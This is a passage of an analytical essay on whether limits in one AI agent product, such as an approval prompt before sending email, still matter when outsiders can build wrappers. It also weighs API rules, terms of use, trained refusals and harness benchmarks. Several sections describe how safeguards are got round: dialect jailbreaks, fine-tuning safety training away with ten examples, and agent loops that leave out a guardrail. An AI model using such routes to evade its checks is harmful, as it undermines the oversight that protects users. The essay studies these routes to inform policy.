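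The company's version of the excuse has the same gaps. Engineers who aren't building an auto-send feature can build something else, perhaps a better way to review drafts. The outsider who builds the wrapper has to put off other projects. The wrapper may also be less secure than the company's own feature would have been, since a product with 5,000 users may not have the security staff of one with millions. That difference counts against the cautious company, because users who leave for the wrapper may end up with something worse than the feature it chose not to build.

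Glover admits that side effects will not always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family, no influence and no other job offer might do more good by taking the work. By the same reasoning, a start-up that nobody imitates has a weaker case for restraint than a company whose products others copy.

Some people would refuse to take part regardless of the effect on the outcome. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that a brave person should have no part in a lie even if the lie prevails without him. A company could likewise decide that no email will go out unread from its own product, whatever happens elsewhere. Glover respects people who act this way but distrusts the principle, because others may suffer for one person's refusal. By the formula, that would happen if leakage is above 1, because the company's refusal would then increase the amount of unread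 email. If leakage is exactly 1, the refusal doesn't change the amount.

### Four ways to keep leakage low

Defaults, switching costs, market share and norms could keep leakage below 1 or give a limit effects beyond the product that contains it. Evidence for one of these mechanisms is not evidence for the others.

A default, the setting a user gets without choosing, can reduce use of the alternative even when it is one click away, as with the Auto mode that lets Claude send Gmail messages without asking. To show that a cautious default matters, a company would need to assign the setting at random and find that far fewer people use the autonomous mode when they have to turn it on. The gap would have to last for months, because one that closes within a week only shows that people needed time to find the menu. The company would also need to know whether people in the cautious group were also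 running another agent.

Switching costs are the money, time and skill needed to move to another product, and any data lost in the move. If hardly anyone leaves an assistant that can't send email, switching costs may be keeping them, or they may never have wanted the feature, in which case *N* was small all along and the limit had little to prevent. These explanations can be tested when moving becomes easier. If departures jump after a rival offers a tool that transfers a user's settings and history in one step, switching costs were holding people back, but if departures stay flat, they probably weren't.

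Market share matters mainly because it affects *N*. The same limit covers more people in a product with half the market than in one with a fiftieth, even if the leakage rate is identical. Share also affects the leakage rate when the large products have similar limits, because a user who switches from one to another is still under a similar limit. This is roughly what happened with encryption, where no big American seller was willing to break the rules. The relevant evidence is where departing users go and whether the restricted product keeps its share. A product that loses a tenth of its remaining users every month will have lost more than 70% of them within a year, and its limit will then apply to few people.

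Norms could reduce use among people who have never opened the product. If a rival with another 200,000 such users adopted the same limit, and leakage there was also 0.3, the total fall in the first example would double to 280,000. An observer could credit the first company with the additional fall only after finding that the rival followed its example or responded to customers who had come to expect an approval prompt. If the rival added the prompt because its own agent had emailed the wrong client, the change would not be evidence of a norm.

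Lessig and Glover both describe how such a process might reinforce itself. In Lessig's version, as more websites ask for digital identification, more people carry it, which encourages more websites to ask. Glover calls similar processes spirals. When a small party wins more votes than expected, it seems more worth voting for next time, and when people sell a currency, others have a reason to sell it too. But Glover warns that it is often impossible to say even roughly where a spiral will begin. Lessig met this problem when he began revising the 1999 edition of his book. A friend pointed out that the perfectly regulable internet it had predicted had not arrived, and Lessig conceded that his theory had not explained what would provide the final push. It is therefore risky to count on a norm spreading, even for a company that others do watch closely.

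### Cheaper building and rising leakage

Supporters of the wrapper argument can accept that leakage is below 1 today but reply that it will not stay below 1. As building agents gets cheaper, more people build them, the products improve, and users can more easily leave the limited product. Better models also increase the pressure to remove the human reviewer, as Gwern argued, so more people have a reason to leave.

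Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* about restrictions on what AI systems can do and who can get them. They cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, they note, the company Mosaic claimed it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 took. With that many developers, some will release models without safeguards, and even if some countries require safeguards, others probably won't.

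These figures are about training models, which a wrapper's builder does not have to do, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Bernardi and colleagues' conclusion is also milder than the wrapper argument's. They say that relying solely on such restrictions will become less feasible, and they recommend adding measures that help society cope with AI once it has spread. Some of those measures merely make harmful uses harder or more expensive, so recommending them makes sense only if obstacles that people can overcome still deter some people.

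Making wrappers cheaper to build also doesn't automatically increase leakage, because the saving goes to the programmer and not to the user who has to switch. If the number of wrappers grows from ten to a thousand but the same 30,000 people use them, *m* stays the same.

Even if leakage does climb towards 1, the limit may prevent some autonomous use in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that leakage is 0.3 in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third. For 200,000 people, the limit prevents 140,000 users' worth of autonomous use in the first year, 80,000 in the second and 20,000 in the third. Over the three years, that is 240,000 out of a possible 600,000, or 40%. For supporters of differential development, who care about which technologies arrive first, most of the benefit would come in the first year.

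Proponents of the wrapper argument can answer that three years is optimistic, and that leakage might go from 0.3 to 0.9 in three months. They would then have to show that *m* or *k* is rising that fast. Counting new wrappers would not show this, because leakage depends on how many people leave the cautious product to use them and how much those people hand over.

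## The case for putting limits in the model, the API or the place of use

Leaving the send button out of one mail assistant changes one program among the many that can run the same model. *AI as systems not just models*, an essay on how developers test AI, has some notation that helps here. Write *S*(*m*) for the set of systems built on a model *m*, and *φ*(*s*) for how well a system *s* does on some test. The score that a developer reports for the model is then roughly

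*φ*<sub>reported</sub>(*m*) ≈ max *φ*(*s*) over all *s* in *S*(*m*),

the score of the best system that uses it. One company's restraint removes at most one system from the set, and the maximum stays the same as long as somebody else builds a good one. People who worry mainly about that maximum have reason to concede the wrapper argument and put the limit somewhere else.

### Structured access and the GPT-3 approvals

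Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for putting limits in the API. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but then anyone can copy and alter the model. Under what Shevlane calls structured access, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers and controls what customers do with the model.

Limiting how a model is used takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who can use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to offer diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop customers from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy of it.

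Shevlane gives an example of a failed limit that closely resembles the wrapper argument. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could get all of the model's replies, including the offensive ones. Shevlane grants that people determined enough to find a substitute might use the model more responsibly on average, but considers this a very imprecise way to control use.

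OpenAI's early API came closer to what he had in mind. Programmers needed OpenAI's approval to build an application on GPT-3. OpenAI treated some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It wanted to keep outsiders from building open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that a chatbot confined to mathematics would probably be acceptable.

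A programmer could try to confine the chatbot using only text. In Shevlane's illustration, the application places three sample exchanges before each user's question. In two of them, the chatbot answers a question about mathematics. In the third, someone asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the chatbot replies that it only answers questions about mathematics. The examples were meant to get GPT-3 to continue the pattern.

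On its own, that template is a weak application-layer restriction, since the programmer could delete it in seconds. But OpenAI could see the prompts that an approved application sent, so in theory it could notice the deletion and cut off access. The approval regime made a product's limits a condition of using the API. For email, the same regime could have required every program with a sending tool to show its drafts to a person before sending them.

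In March 2023, OpenAI ended the reviews and, in the same announcement, opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside programmers. It said in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that better automated monitoring had made it possible to end the reviews. OpenAI also said that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made its terms "more developer-friendly", Gizmodo (2023) reported.

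The high approval rate doesn't show whether the reviews had achieved anything. Perhaps few programmers wanted to build anything objectionable. Or perhaps the ones who wanted to read the rules and never applied, in which case the reviews were working. AutoGPT appeared before the end of the same month, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had also just released a much better model, GPT-4.

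Monitoring is a poor replacement for this kind of limit. Someone who monitors only the requests may not be able to tell whether a person reads the emails before the program sends them, but a reviewer can ask the programmer.

The episode also illustrates an objection Shevlane anticipated, that structured access concentrates power in developers with a commercial interest in selling access. OpenAI both created and abolished the approval regime on its own authority. Shevlane suggests that governments could set the rules instead, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubts that publishing the weights would share out the power, because it would let everyone use the model but give nobody a say in how others use it.

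### What terms of use achieve

OpenAI and its competitors kept their written rules in place. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Many concern content, such as harassment or disinformation, and are unrelated to whether a person approves an agent's actions. But five developers had rules against automated posting. AI21 Labs, for example, barred customers from posting its models' output "automatically (without human intervention)" on any public site where more than 100 people might see it.

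AI21's rule is close to a contractual version of an approval prompt, and it covered every application on the company's platform. It would not have covered the email to Maria, because that email has only one reader. Three of the five developers, BigCode, BigScience and Databricks, published their models' weights, so they had few ways to find out whether anyone obeyed their rules.

Developers that published their model weights had an average of 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for those that didn't. Klyman suggests that this may be partly because they often cannot enforce their rules against individuals, so another rule adds little burden. Closed developers also have trouble with enforcement. Klyman cites experiments in which people got past technical safeguards by phrasing requests in uncommon dialects, or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) through the developer's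 own API. He expects the policies to influence companies, which worry about legal risk, more than individuals, but adds that most users don't want to produce prohibited content.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, are more doubtful. They report that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction against people who broke their terms. They think a developer that tried might well lose, because copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its output. The terms also bind only people who deal with the developer, so if a customer publishes some output, a stranger can use it without having agreed to them.

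For an agent that depends on an API, suspension matters more than lawsuits. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a customer without going to court, and the customer's agent then has no model to run on. The legal doubts weaken licences for downloadable models more, because the developer cannot withdraw access to those models. But a developer has to detect a breach before it can suspend anyone, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens because, as Klyman found, developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

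### A predictor without goals

A limit trained into the model applies to every program that uses it. Refusals already work this way, with mixed success. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough change, in which the model only estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own.

They worry that ordinary training gives models goals that nobody specified. Models learn to imitate human writing, and humans have goals. Later training rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. The proposed model, the Scientist AI Predictor, is meant to avoid both problems. Before training, a program separates facts, such as measurements and proofs, from communications, which it records in the form "this person claimed X". The Predictor learns to explain why people made their claims, instead of learning to talk as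 they do. Its training also never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. It could learn to predict that an announcement will cause a bank run, but its training would not reward it for causing or preventing one.

The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, determines what happens to the answer. It includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with withholding it. (If the harm has probability *p*, its log-odds are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].) When the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

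The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before training, Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns with each of 100 users to cause widespread harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. These numbers are only illustrative, since the theorem does not assume independence,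 and nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a small, proven bound would not answer the wrapper argument. Their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system" and do not cover harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. In the tool AI debate, they have an answer to Yudkowsky, who feared dangers inside the tool, but not to Sotala, who expected somebody to build an agent anyway.

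That builder could write a program that lists 20 possible actions, asks the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carries out the most promising one. Repeating this for five steps would take 100 queries. This is Tallinn's "master" program again, and because the guardrail is part of the scaffold, the program could leave it out. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the weights private and sell only answers that had passed through its own guardrail, so the limit in the model would depend on a limit in the API.

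A simpler limit at this layer might do more against wrappers: the developer could choose not to train its models for long tasks. AutoGPT's early failures showed that a loop cannot make up for a model that is poor at such tasks, so the developer would be withholding something that outsiders cannot add in a weekend. This would lower the maximum over *S*(*m*). The developer would also lose a lot of business, since customers could no longer use its models for long coding jobs.

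### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the file, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A developer therefore can't prevent its model from writing phishing emails unless it blocks the model from writing emails altogether.

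Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about homework questions, which a model cannot distinguish from any others, and about disinformation, which a propagandist can make by adding misleading context to accurate summaries. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also listed non-consensual intimate images until a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether anyone consented. Many developers deal with this by having their models refuse all nudes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is an acceptable tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify.

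They would put most defences where attackers use the output. For phishing, these would be email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also see an advantage in hosted models, because a provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack itself, instead of judging each request as it arrives.

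O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless. The remaining question is which limits belong where, and the phishing example suggests putting a limit wherever someone can tell the harmful use from the harmless one.

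A limit on sending unread email depends on whether a person has looked at the draft. The application can record this because it displays the draft, but the API provider and the recipient's mail server usually cannot tell. If a limit belongs in the layer with the best information, the approval prompt is already in the right place, which is an argument against moving it. However, the application is also the easiest layer to avoid.

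The phishing argument is also weaker for careless users than for criminals. A criminal hides the context, but someone who wants an empty inbox has no reason to, so the model's context usually shows that it is about to send an email and what the email is about. A developer could train the model to require confirmation before sending anything that commits the user to a payment. This would be less reliable than a confirmation step in the application's code, but outside programs would get it by default. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to other failures.

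*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving sensitive outputs only to verified users, which would supply some of the missing context at the API. A virologist with a confirmed employer might get an answer that an anonymous account could not. The proposal is only a high-level framework, however, and a provider that knows who is asking still can't tell how the output will be used, such as whether a verified accountant will read a generated email before sending it.

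### The same argument one layer down

If OpenAI brought back its reviews and rejected every agent that sends email that no person has read, programmers could move to Anthropic's API or Google's. Users of an agent product that already offers a choice of providers might only have to change a setting. If all the commercial providers adopted the rule, programmers could still run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, without going through a provider. The argument against limits in one product therefore also applies to limits in one API, and eventually to limits in all of them.

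| Limit | How someone avoids it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt in one product | Uses a wrapper on the same model | Code that one programmer can share with everyone |
| Rules of one API | Moves to a rival's API | A new account and some retesting |
| Rules of every commercial API | Runs an open-weight model | Suitable hardware, and perhaps a weaker model |
| Refusals in an open-weight model | Fine-tunes them away | A few training examples |
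| Filter on the recipient's mail server | Disguises the message | Skill, since the sender cannot choose another server |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own API, and to a downloadable model. So even a hosted model's refusals are only as secure as the provider's checks on fine-tuning, which are among the modification controls Shevlane called for.

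Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to places where nobody can watch them. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past export controls.

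These figures show that people get around restrictions, but not how often. A firm with one offender among 5,000 employees counts towards Gartner's 69% just as much as a firm where everybody ignores the ban. To estimate how often restrictions fail, a researcher would also need to know how many employees gave up the tools and how many chips never reached the buyers who wanted them.

How much a rule across all commercial APIs can achieve depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 and claimed that it rivalled the leading proprietary systems. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first model of the same type, the previous September, so if DeepSeek's claim was fair, the lag was about four months. This is a rough estimate from a single release, and the gap may have changed since.

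With a lag of four months, restricting the newest closed models would delay the same capability elsewhere by about four months. That would hold up someone who needs the best available model to break into a company's network, but not someone who wants software to answer routine email, which older models can already do. Gomes points out that developers now release small models specifically for people to run on their own machines. An API rule is therefore more promising against hacking than against unread email, if the provider can recognise the hacking.

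One advantage of putting defences at the recipient's end is that they apply whatever software the sender uses. A sender chooses the product, the API and the model, but Maria or her employer chooses her mail server, and a phishing filter on that server applies to mail from every sender.

*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends controls at the place of use on the physical steps towards a biological weapon, such as DNA synthesis, partly because these controls depend less on whether AI models are open or closed. But the person who orders DNA chooses the supplier, so a supplier that screens its orders can lose customers to one that doesn't. Shevlane adds that DNA synthesis machines are becoming more widely available, which has led to calls for manufacturers to build locks into them.

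Maria's filter also has nothing to flag when an agent politely agrees to the wrong Thursday. The sender or a colleague in the sender's office could catch that mistake, but the Gartner survey suggests that office rules are not fully effective either.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If the existence of a workaround showed that a limit constrains nothing, then API rules, trained refusals, export controls and DNA screening would all constrain nothing. Anyone who uses the wrapper argument against approval prompts while favouring stricter API rules has to reject that conclusion. They can say that API rules are bypassed less often, but then they are comparing rates of bypass and have given up the idea that the existence of a workaround settles the matter.

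The claim is plausible, since writing a harness is much cheaper than training a model. But limits in lower layers are less precise. If a developer trained its model to ask before every email, it would ask even in a program that already shows users each draft. If an API provider banned tools that send messages, the ban would also stop an airline from emailing boarding passes.

Limits in different layers can also add to one another. In the earlier example of 200,000 people, the product's limit prevented unread sending by 140,000 and left 60,000 using wrappers. Suppose an API rule stops 40,000 of those 60,000, but 10,000 of the people it stops move to rival or open-weight models. Leakage then falls from 60,000 people to 30,000, or from a rate of 0.3 to 0.15. The product's limit still accounts for 140,000 of the 170,000 prevented. If the company had offered automatic sending in its own app, an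 API rule for outsiders would not have affected most of this use.

European law already divides duties between layers. According to Klyman, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. Providers have further duties if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider of the finished system has other duties, which depend on the system's purpose. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, these include designing the system so that people can oversee it. The builder of a wrapper can therefore have a legal duty to keep a person involved even when the model's developer has none, although an ordinary mail agent would probably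 not count as high-risk.

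## How much work it takes to rebuild what a product leaves out

The wrapper argument works only if missing features are easy to rebuild, and that depends on what the programmer wants to end up with. A loop that simply runs takes the least work. A harness that gets nearly as much out of the model as the best ones do takes more, and running a reliable, secure service that connects to its users' accounts takes more still. A user deciding whether to leave the drafting assistant cares about the service, but people who say that anyone could rebuild a missing feature in a weekend are usually thinking of the loop.

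### The loop

Educated Guesswork's whole program took under 350 lines, and the loop itself can be much shorter. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) print a loop of fewer than 20 lines. They use it to control robots but describe it as the same loop that drives coding agents. It is short partly because it calls other functions to assemble the text the model reads and to carry out the tool calls, and much of the work is in those functions.

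A better measure is mini-SWE-agent, a complete program that fixes software bugs. The project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, lists 100 lines of Python for the agent and another 100 for the connection to the model, the environment where commands run, and the script that starts it. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts it at about 9,000 lines. The larger figure probably covers the whole package and the smaller one only its core. An outsider can download the code instead of writing it, so the difference hardly matters to them.

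### What larger coding agents add

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, including mini-SWE-agent, to find out what else goes into a harness. The agents give the model between 0 and 37 tools. Aider has none, because its user chooses the files and the program extracts the model's edits from ordinary text. Moatless Tools has 37, and a typical session uses about 15 of them.

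The agents differ less than these counts suggest. Every agent that lets the model choose its own next step can read, search, edit and run code. Moatless Tools has separate tools for finding a class, a function and a snippet of code, while in mini-SWE-agent the model does everything by typing commands into one tool, the command line.

The loops vary more. Eleven of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop, while mini-SWE-agent and one other come close to using a single simple structure. An agent might let the model work step by step, then run the project's tests and return any error messages to the model so it can try again. Others make several complete attempts and pick the best. Moatless Tools can search through a tree of possible edits with the method AlphaGo used to choose moves in the board game Go.

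mini-SWE-agent also has no way to handle a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when the conversation outgrows that limit, mini-SWE-agent crashes. Most of the other agents shorten the history first, often through compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part of the conversation. Google's Gemini CLI even follows the summary with a check for missing information. mini-SWE-agent also remembers nothing from one session to the next.

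Rombaut didn't test how well the agents work, so the study can't establish that the extra parts are worth having. But the agents it covers include Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, so two of the companies that sell models also publish the code of a full-sized harness. An outsider who wants automatic retries or compaction can start from the developer's own version.

### Small and large harnesses on the same model

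SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from Python projects. Its maintainers run every model in mini-SWE-agent when they want to compare models rather than harnesses. According to its project page, mini-SWE-agent scores over 74%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with mini-SWE-agent, at an average cost of $1.29 per problem, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a model from DeepSeek both scored above 96%.

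So a fuller harness could add at most three points to Opus 5's score on this test. The small harness reached that score mainly because it ran much better models than AutoGPT did.

SWE-bench has flaws that make harnesses look less important than they are. Rombaut notes that some problem descriptions leak the solution and others contain more detail than a real bug report would. A model needs little help from its harness when the problem description contains the answer. Vals AI now keeps its SWE-bench results only as an archive.

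METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares harnesses on a different set of tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own harnesses and in their developers' commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex. Neither commercial harness did better than METR's. One of METR's harnesses is a plain loop, and the other adds a second agent that advises before each action. METR's staff build harnesses professionally, so the result shows that a skilled outsider can match Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks like these, but it is weaker evidence about a hobbyist.

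Coding may be an unusually easy case. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on other kinds of work too. It was designed to measure whether agents learn from experience, but it also reports their scores without that learning. Those scores allow a comparison of OpenClaw with Nanobot, a smaller agent that its makers call lightweight, on the same three models. Each cell below gives OpenClaw's score first and Nanobot's second.

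| Model | Web research | Algorithms | Software repair | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.8 / 8.7 | 51.9 / 52.7 | 42.3 / 45.8 | 43.6 / 43.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.8 / 12.8 | 52.7 / 57.8 | 66.7 / 62.5 | 55.8 / 53.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 69.0 | 25.0 / 17.3 | 44.1 / 43.2 |

Nanobot is ahead in four of the 12 comparisons, and most of the gaps are small relative to the scores' standard errors of about three to six points. The exception is web research on the largest model, where OpenClaw scores 31.8% and Nanobot 12.8%. Moving from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one raised OpenClaw's score on that task by 21 points but Nanobot's by only four. Something in Nanobot, the lighter harness, apparently kept the better model from helping much, which testing on algorithms alone would not have revealed.

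### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% on another harness, the Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness is deliberately plain and treats every company's model alike. Only the notes the model selects carry over between moves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

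The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. With the effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best score on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at maximum effort, with the test costing about $17,000, compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

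Outside programmers can buy retained reasoning and compaction from OpenAI. Rebuilding these features would take a great deal of work if only OpenAI's own products had them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes both as settings in its API and recommends that programmers turn them on. OpenAI investigated after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the benchmark's games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also suggest that the settings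 help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the API as one of the places where the company would sell that model.

For this task, a programmer could turn a poor harness into an excellent one by changing two settings, but would have to know about them. OpenAI says it had already seen other testers get low scores with harnesses that threw away the reasoning, and those testers were presumably more expert than most people who build mail programs.

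Buying the features also ties the programmer more closely to OpenAI. A rival's model cannot use reasoning that OpenAI has stored in a form only its own models can read, so a programmer who switches to another API to escape OpenAI's rules may have to redo part of the harness and test it again. OpenAI could also weaken outside agents, without changing the model or its own products, if it stopped selling the features or sold them only to approved customers.

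Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 running in a harness that writes the game's history to a file. The model searches the file with ordinary command-line tools, so it doesn't have to hold everything in the conversation. Strands Agents is advertising its software, and it compares the result with ARC Prize's 30.16% for the same model. That comparison is doubtful, because the Strands Agents run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while ARC Prize bases its headline scores on games it keeps private. The harness is open source, so its design is still useful to outsiders.

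### Whether stronger models need less help

If models keep learning to organise their own work, a programmer might eventually need to write little more than the loop. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this idea in September and October 2026 with a general agent that ran unchanged on puzzle games, mazes and practical command-line tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov compared it with an agent he had designed for those games.

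The specialised agent sorted its records by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked, and handled restarts after a loss. It had no extra information about the rules of any game, and the general agent could have taken all of these steps itself. The last column of the table gives the share of the points the general agent missed that the specialised agent recovered.

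| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Gap in points | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 53.19 | 25.62 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 71.11 | 20.66 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81 | 92.24 | 21.43 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59 | 97.85 | 8.26 | 79% |

The specialised harness added about 26 points to the weakest combination's score and 8 to the strongest's. The strongest combination had only about 10 points left to gain, however, so the harness gave it a larger share of the possible improvement than it gave the weakest. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether stronger models need less help, and the harness might again make a large difference on a harder set of games.

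The absolute scores may matter more to an outsider. GPT-5.6 Sol with the general agent beat GPT-5.5 with the specialised agent by more than 18 points, so a programmer who did no specialised work and waited for the next model would have overtaken an expert who had tuned a harness for the old one. Better models make the outsider's job easier if users leave a restricted product as soon as an alternative is good enough. But if users compare the alternative with the best product on sale, which also gets the new model, the programmer still has to catch up with that product.

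A little code can close part of the gap between a general agent and a specialised one. Rodionov added a small script that restarted the game after a loss, a decision he had previously left to the model, which already had instructions to restart at that point. The script alone recovered between 34% and 60% of the difference between the specialised agent and a slightly improved general one. The improvement was a single changed instruction, to stop and report when unsure. A script, not a person, answered these reports with an instruction to carry on, yet scores on the games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points.

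Finding out which few lines matter is harder than writing them. Rodionov's reported runs, over all three kinds of task, took almost three weeks and used eight Codex subscriptions. Better harnesses can also cost more to run. With the weakest combination, the specialised agent used nearly seven times as many price-weighted tokens (the units of text providers charge for) as the general agent, and with the strongest it used 1.7 times as many. Rodionov could not separate the benefit of better organisation from that of more computation.

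Even his general agent had a substantial harness, since it ran on Codex, where OpenAI's own code managed the conversation and the tools. The experiment therefore tests whether a strong model still benefits from a harness made for one kind of task. It provides little evidence about whether such a model could work with a harness as small as mini-SWE-agent's.

### Reliability, security and accounts

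Wang and colleagues point out that a coding agent has two built-in advantages because it works in software. It can read the state of its world exactly, because code is text, and it can find out whether an action worked by running a test. A robot has neither advantage. When its gripper closes, its surroundings provide no signal of whether it is holding the cup.

They use some simple probability to explain why reliable checking matters. Suppose a task has *n* steps and each step succeeds with probability *p*. Without any checking, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten steps at 85% each, that is about 20%. Now suppose the harness checks every step and allows up to *k* attempts, and that the check gives the right verdict with probability *α*. The chance that an attempt leads to a retry is

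*r* = *p*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *p*)*α*,

and the chance that the step ends in a real success is

*p*\* = *pα*(1 − *r*<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *r*).

With five attempts and a check that is right 90% of the time, each step succeeds about 98% of the time and the ten-step task about 82%. With a random check, the task succeeds about 14% of the time, which is worse than not checking. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the one before.

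An email agent has only one of the coding agent's advantages. It can read a mailbox as easily as a coding agent reads code, but a mail server's reply confirms only that the server accepted the message. It doesn't show whether the message named the right Thursday. The agent also can't retry an email it has already sent. To make the service reliable, the builder needs a good check before sending, and the obvious one is to have a person read the draft. That restores the approval step the wrapper was supposed to remove. An automatic check could replace the person, but the builder would have to make it accurate enough.

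The agents in Rombaut's study take different approaches to security. Aider, Gemini CLI and OpenCode run commands directly on the user's computer and rely on the user's supervision or on rules about what needs approval. Five others run commands inside a container, which keeps those commands away from the user's files. Codex CLI restricts access to files and the network. It also has a second model score the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and blocks calls that score above 80.

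An outsider can copy these protections too, but then has to maintain them. DARS-Agent, which adds a new kind of search to an existing agent called SWE-agent, is a modified copy of the whole program. Rombaut notes that fixes to either program no longer reach the other. If somebody copied a mail wrapper and then neglected the copy, it could keep a security hole long after the original's developers had fixed it.

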